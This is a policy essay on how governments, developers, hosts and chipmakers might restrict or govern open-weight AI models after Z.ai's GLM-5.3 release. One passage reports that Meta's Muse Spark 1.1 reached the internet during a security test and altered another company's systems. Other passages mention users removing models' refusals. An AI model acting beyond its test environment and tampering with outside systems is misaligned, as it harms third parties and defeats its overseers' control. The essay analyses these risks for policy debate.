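Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Customers could use it on Z.ai's servers, but the company held back the weights for more security checks, which it expected to take two weeks. According to KrASIA, Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai writes in the model card that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

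Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, after an 11-day delay, the Italian technology company noze (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. The delay gave Z.ai's partners a short head start in finding flaws. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects, and said in its announcement that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. But 11 days gives organisations very little time to install the fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic can require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models for as long as they offer them, and currently do. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify and use its model once the weights were public.

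The delay apparently didn't cover the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights while the full model's were still due. Flash is the version that can run on an expensive home machine, so the delay did least to limit home use, which is the hardest to observe.

Z.ai also added a condition to the full model's licence, which otherwise closely follows the very permissive MIT licence. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it meets both parts of a test:

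1. It sells access to the model in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
2. It and its affiliates have earned more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition doesn't apply to finished products that build the model into particular features, or to services that only pass requests to another host. Flash has the plain MIT licence, without this condition.

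In practice, the clause affects a few very large cloud companies. It doesn't restrict a criminal at home, who would ignore a licence anyway. These companies have the staff to monitor customers, so giving them a reason not to offer the model could make misuse slightly harder to notice. A security review could make their services safer, but the clause looks more useful for Z.ai's bargaining position than for preventing attacks.

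### Testing duties in the EU, California and New York

Laws on the most capable models mostly define which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The table lists the main rules for developers, with the two state laws as their governors signed them.

| Law | Threshold, in operations | Main duties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of the training data | Exempt from the technical documents if the licence is free enough |
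| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | The above, plus testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | No exemption |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, a report on each new model, incident reports | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No exemption |

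The EU rules are the strictest. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce any risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. The two state laws mainly require developers to be open about their safety practices. Neither gives the state a general power to approve models before release.

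Few models that fit on a home computer reach the EU's higher threshold. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on that much text would take

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a little over half the threshold. It would need about 62 trillion tokens to cross it.

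Much larger models can also fall below the threshold, because the calculation counts only active parameters. A model the size of GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, would take 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 36 trillion tokens. Later training would add to that and might push the total over the threshold. The model would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

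The amount of computation used in training is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its score at building exploits. Legislators still had a good reason to count operations, because a developer can estimate them before anyone has tested the finished model. The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the higher category if it is capable enough, and this power is probably more useful for open-weight models.

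Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can lose the exemption for free licences by restricting who may use a model commercially. GLM-5.3's $10 billion clause would probably disqualify that model, while Flash would qualify. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals doesn't take on the developer's duties, because the guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as a new developer only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that.

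### US federal policy

The US government has studied open weights for years without restricting them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, compared the benefits of open weights with the risks they add beyond those of existing technology. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency advised against restrictions "at this time" and recommended continued monitoring. NTIA did so even though it recognised that nobody can withdraw published weights.

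The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights. It also called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly to help American models become standard around the world.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licences for publishing AI models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Developers and the government can also choose trusted partners to receive early access and protect critical infrastructure (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

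On 4 August officials showed AI companies the framework for these reviews, which exempted open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the 4 August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. More than two months later the government still hadn't published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it remains unclear which models are covered.

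Government testers often get access to an open model only when the public does. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. That was too late to affect the release, though defenders could still use the results as a warning.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption makes no sense. The main example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. A configuration mistake let the model reach the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from tests that the older one would face.

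Developers can test a model with its refusals removed before releasing it. If it is too dangerous in that state, they can keep the weights private so users can't modify them. This answers critics who say pre-release testing is pointless because users can strip out a model's safeguards after it passes. MacCarthy gives these critics a different reply, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. His reply is weaker because the developer of a closed model controls its fine-tuning service and can shut it down.

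A law that made publication depend on passing such a test might conflict with the US constitution's protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that encryption source code was protected speech and that export licensing was an unlawful restraint on publishing it, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. It is less clear that weights are protected, because people write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads billions of weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

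### China's choice

Many of the strongest open language models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop their release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says the government clearly has the power to do so and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Open releases benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, winning attention for start-ups looking for investment, and undercutting the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that have too few processors to serve many customers while training new models.

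In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", but he also called for security and controllability, and ended by urging better protection against losing control of AI. Webster disagrees with observers who took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights. The Chinese government regularly demands both development and security, and Webster thinks it hasn't decided how to balance them for open weights.

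Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to restrictions, since the Chinese state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An AI-assisted cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely trigger. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, mentions reports that Beijing is considering export limits on new open-weight models and suspects that the period of frequent, highly capable releases is ending. GLM-5.3 was released a month later, so any such change had not happened by then.

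### What model hosts can remove

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people download them from a website such as Hugging Face. The site can delete a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or remove altered copies while keeping the original. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a message board notorious for abuse, but copies kept circulating elsewhere.

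Popular models spread much faster than that. By 2 September, eight days after GLM-5.3's release, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash, according to noze. Compressed versions of the full model from Unsloth had another 74,544. The GLM-5.3 model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and links to 37 quantised versions. Download counts don't show how many people have a model, because one company's servers may download it many times. But a host that deleted the original at that point would have left a very large number of copies in private hands.

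Removing altered copies of a model is even less effective, because anyone with the original can make the same changes again. Hosts can still make a dangerous version harder to find, which mainly stops people who are only curious or who lack technical skill.

MacCarthy thinks a US ban on open models is worth imposing. Supporters of open models often argue that a ban would stop legitimate companies while criminals downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. People would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it with a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law.

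That argument holds better for large models than for small ones. A business is unlikely to build a product on a model that no reputable cloud company will run, and a criminal who needs a data-centre server would have to find a less careful provider. But a 17 GB file like the one Willison uses for Qwen3.8 27B fits on a cheap memory stick, and people can share it over file-sharing networks, as they did with LLaMA.

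### Cloud companies and data-centre chips

Cloud companies can check their customers' identities and close accounts they find attackers using. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump later revoked the order that the reporting requirement was based on.

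Even that reporting duty would have missed people who only run a finished model. Training a leading model occupies thousands of processors for weeks, but running GLM-5.3 at 8 bits takes a single server with eight H200 processors, and renting one looks like ordinary use by a small business. The Japanese institute's tests of GLM-5.3 cost only $679, so a spending limit low enough to catch similar work would also catch many harmless customers.

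Identity checks on cloud customers could still help investigators after an attack, if the provider has kept records. They would do little against criminals who use false papers, rent servers abroad or hijack someone else's machine. Cloud providers could detect more by examining what customers run, but companies rent private servers partly to keep their data away from outsiders. A hospital that chose open weights for confidentiality would lose much of that confidentiality if its provider inspected its work.

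The newest US chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to get around limits on importing the chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

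If that is right, the rule could lengthen the lag between open and closed models by slowing the companies that train the best open ones, but it can't affect weights that are already public. It may also encourage Chinese companies to rely on Chinese-made chips. Z.ai published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend processors on the day it released the weights.

### Limits on consumer graphics cards

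Identity checks at cloud companies and rules about data centres do not affect a graphics card that someone already owns. The shop may have a record of the sale, but nobody receives a record of what the card computes.

US export rules cover the fastest gaming cards. The limits are based on a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090, which gives 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285. The limit for sales to China without a licence is 4,800, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for that market. The rules restrict which cards people in China can buy legally but don't affect how owners anywhere use them.

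Most proposals to build controls into chips concern those used in data centres. A 2025 US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make sellers equip export-controlled chips with a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. Some researchers also propose adding a secure component that would let a chip run only approved kinds of large-scale work. Both ideas suit a few million expensive processors in known buildings far better than graphics cards in private homes.

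In 2021 Nvidia tried to limit what some of its consumer cards could do, for commercial reasons. It designed them to recognise the calculations for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run them at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards to gamers. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card model. By May 2022 a mining company had bypassed the limit completely.

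Ethereum mining was also an unusually easy target because all miners ran the same calculation. Image models, by contrast, rely on the same matrix multiplications as software that sharpens video game graphics. A graphics card performs the same operations on the same weights whether it is generating a landscape or a fake nude of a colleague, so a monitoring program would have to inspect the prompt or the finished picture to tell them apart.

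The monitor would have to report what it found or stop the process. Reporting would end the privacy that many people want from a local model, and a graphics card that needed permission over the internet would no longer work offline. The monitor would also flag some innocent pictures, as a classifier that scanned private messages would.

Limiting the memory on new graphics cards would avoid this surveillance. A limit of 8 GB would rule out most of the better language models, but it would do little against sexual abuse imagery, because Z-Image-Turbo's generator takes up only about 6 GB at 8 bits. The millions of cards already in people's homes would also keep working, so the limit seems to offer far too little protection to justify taking useful memory away from gamers and video editors.

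### Export controls on weights

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information leave a country or reach a foreigner inside it. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. According to Tech Policy Press, the reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights once they have spread worldwide. It also reports that the Commerce Department doesn't enforce the rule.

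The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 treated the use of a hosted model as an export, and its legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that briefly seeing an item doesn't necessarily count as receiving the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, as a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet. According to an article in Lawfare, this suggests that existing law doesn't cover such use.

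Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that a few organisations control and everyone else has to pass through. Unpublished weights qualify because only the developer has them, which is no longer true once a file has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Advanced chips also qualify, since very few companies can make them, as do large cloud services to a lesser extent.

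An export rule for American open models would have to apply before publication, so it would in effect require developers to get a licence to publish. The United States doesn't control the publication of Chinese models. It can put a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which bars sellers from supplying it with American technology without a licence, but Z.ai has released its strongest models since it was added to the list in January 2025.

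The US government has also considered acting against the use of Chinese models in the United States. In 2025 it discussed an order that would have let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". The main complaint at that point was that Moonshot had trained its model on answers from American models. A ban for that reason would protect American companies' investment, but it wouldn't stop a foreign attacker from using the weights.

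### Liability

Courts can order compensation after harm has happened. The person who misused the model is the obvious defendant, but may be anonymous, abroad or without money. Victims may therefore try to sue the developer or a company that hosted the model.

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems, so a person injured by defective software no longer has to prove that its maker was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists but not necessarily a company that publishes a model to win customers. Someone who substantially modifies the product can become liable in the developer's place. A developer could cite this rule in its defence if a criminal had removed the model's refusals.

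Developers argue that they can't foresee everything that millions of strangers will do with a model, and that under unlimited liability only companies rich enough to pay for lawsuits could release open-weight models. Holding a developer liable only if it skipped reasonable tests or ignored their results would address much of this objection. Even then, a victim has to show which model caused the harm, which will often be impossible if the attacker ran it on a private computer.

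Holding hosting companies liable is more practical because they are easy to find and can monitor for misuse. An article in Truth on the Market also argues that companies that provide access to models are well placed to act, although it opposes most restrictions on the models themselves. But strict rules for hosts could lead some users to run models on their own machines, where no company can see what they do.

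### Using the lag

Open models trail closed models at hacking by four to seven months. This gap is most useful to defenders who can use the closed models early, and the June order's provisions on trusted partners are one way to give them that access.

The main difficulty is now fixing software flaws rather than finding them. In July the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren reports that AI tools had probably found them, though nobody had confirmed this. Governments can help by paying to maintain widely used free software and by setting deadlines for important services to install fixes.

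Fixing software flaws is the only measure here that works equally well whether an attacker uses a hosted model, a rented server or a home computer. It doesn't help someone whose classmate has made a fake nude of them, because that involves no software flaw. It is also only a small part of protection against biological threats, which depends more on vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on people who order dangerous genetic material.

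### The case for restricting the most capable releases

Supporters of restrictions point out that nobody can reverse a release. A regulator that wrongly delays a harmless model holds up its users for a few months, but if it wrongly allows a dangerous one, the weights stay available even after everyone recognises the mistake. Testing a small number of leading models before release therefore seems a modest burden, and few supporters want to restrict the smaller models that most people run at home.

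On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out his company's concerns in a July post. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed the post and found the cybersecurity concerns credible, but said that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced tools from sophisticated attackers.

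AI companies have a commercial interest in restricting open-weight models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies ask it to ban them. But MacCarthy, who doesn't sell models, reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous models while calling a general ban on open ones a terrible idea. To deal with foreign releases, MacCarthy proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a few clear, technical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two countries' police forces already work together against online fraud and child abuse networks. MacCarthy adds that the United States would have more to offer in such talks if every model, open or closed, had to pass a safety review to enter its market.

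### The case for open weights

Supporters of openness worry more about who controls powerful AI. Most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to train a leading model, and many can't afford to rely on a foreign service. With open weights, they can adapt a model to their own language and laws, and no foreign company or government can switch it off the way Claude Fable 5 was switched off in June.

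Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, and Uren concludes from this that banning foreign open-weight models would take away a defensive tool for which American companies currently have no good substitute.

Supporters of open models also doubt that one country's restrictions would make anyone safer. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open models, users around the world would probably turn to Chinese ones. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the government against broad restrictions in a joint letter. Nvidia and Meta have a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia sells chips for running models and Meta publishes its own.

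The argument that other countries would still release open models is strong against a ban by the United States alone. It is weaker against testing, because models that pass can still be released. The argument also depends on China continuing to allow releases, which Webster's analysis suggests could change after one serious incident.

### Middle proposals and the facts in dispute

Many proposals lie between a ban and complete freedom. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recommends that Chinese models undergo the same compulsory safety tests as all others. Another article in Just Security favors judging each model's risks separately over controlling exports of all open models, because a duty to check every user's identity would end open access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed.

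Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, combine technical safeguards with common standards and better preparation by society. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer American open models a national priority, so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. This could work for businesses, which have good reasons to choose a safer model if it is equally capable, but criminals would keep using the less safe one.

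Both camps accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree partly about values, such as how much risk justifies concentrating power in a few companies, but several of their disputes are factual, and research could help settle them.

One open question is how much a freely available model adds to what attackers can already do. In 2024, when open models were far less capable, NTIA found too little evidence of added risk, but the same comparison could give a different result for GLM-5.3. Testing how much the model helps people of different skill levels would probably answer the question better than counting known attacks.

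Making safeguards more durable is another way to intervene. If developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a large model so thoroughly that training it back in would be expensive, they could release models that do most of what users want at much less risk. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this may be possible for biology, but nobody has shown it for hacking.

The camps also make different assumptions about how quickly defenders fix flaws. A six-month delay between a closed model and a comparable open one is worth little unless defenders fix most of the important flaws in that time. Governments could measure this now by checking how many of the flaws found by closed models are still unpatched on machines in use when a comparable open model is released.

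Finally, they disagree about whether China would join in. The United States and China train most of the leading models, so an agreement between them could control the largest releases for a while. Without one, an American restriction would mainly lead people to download models from other countries instead.
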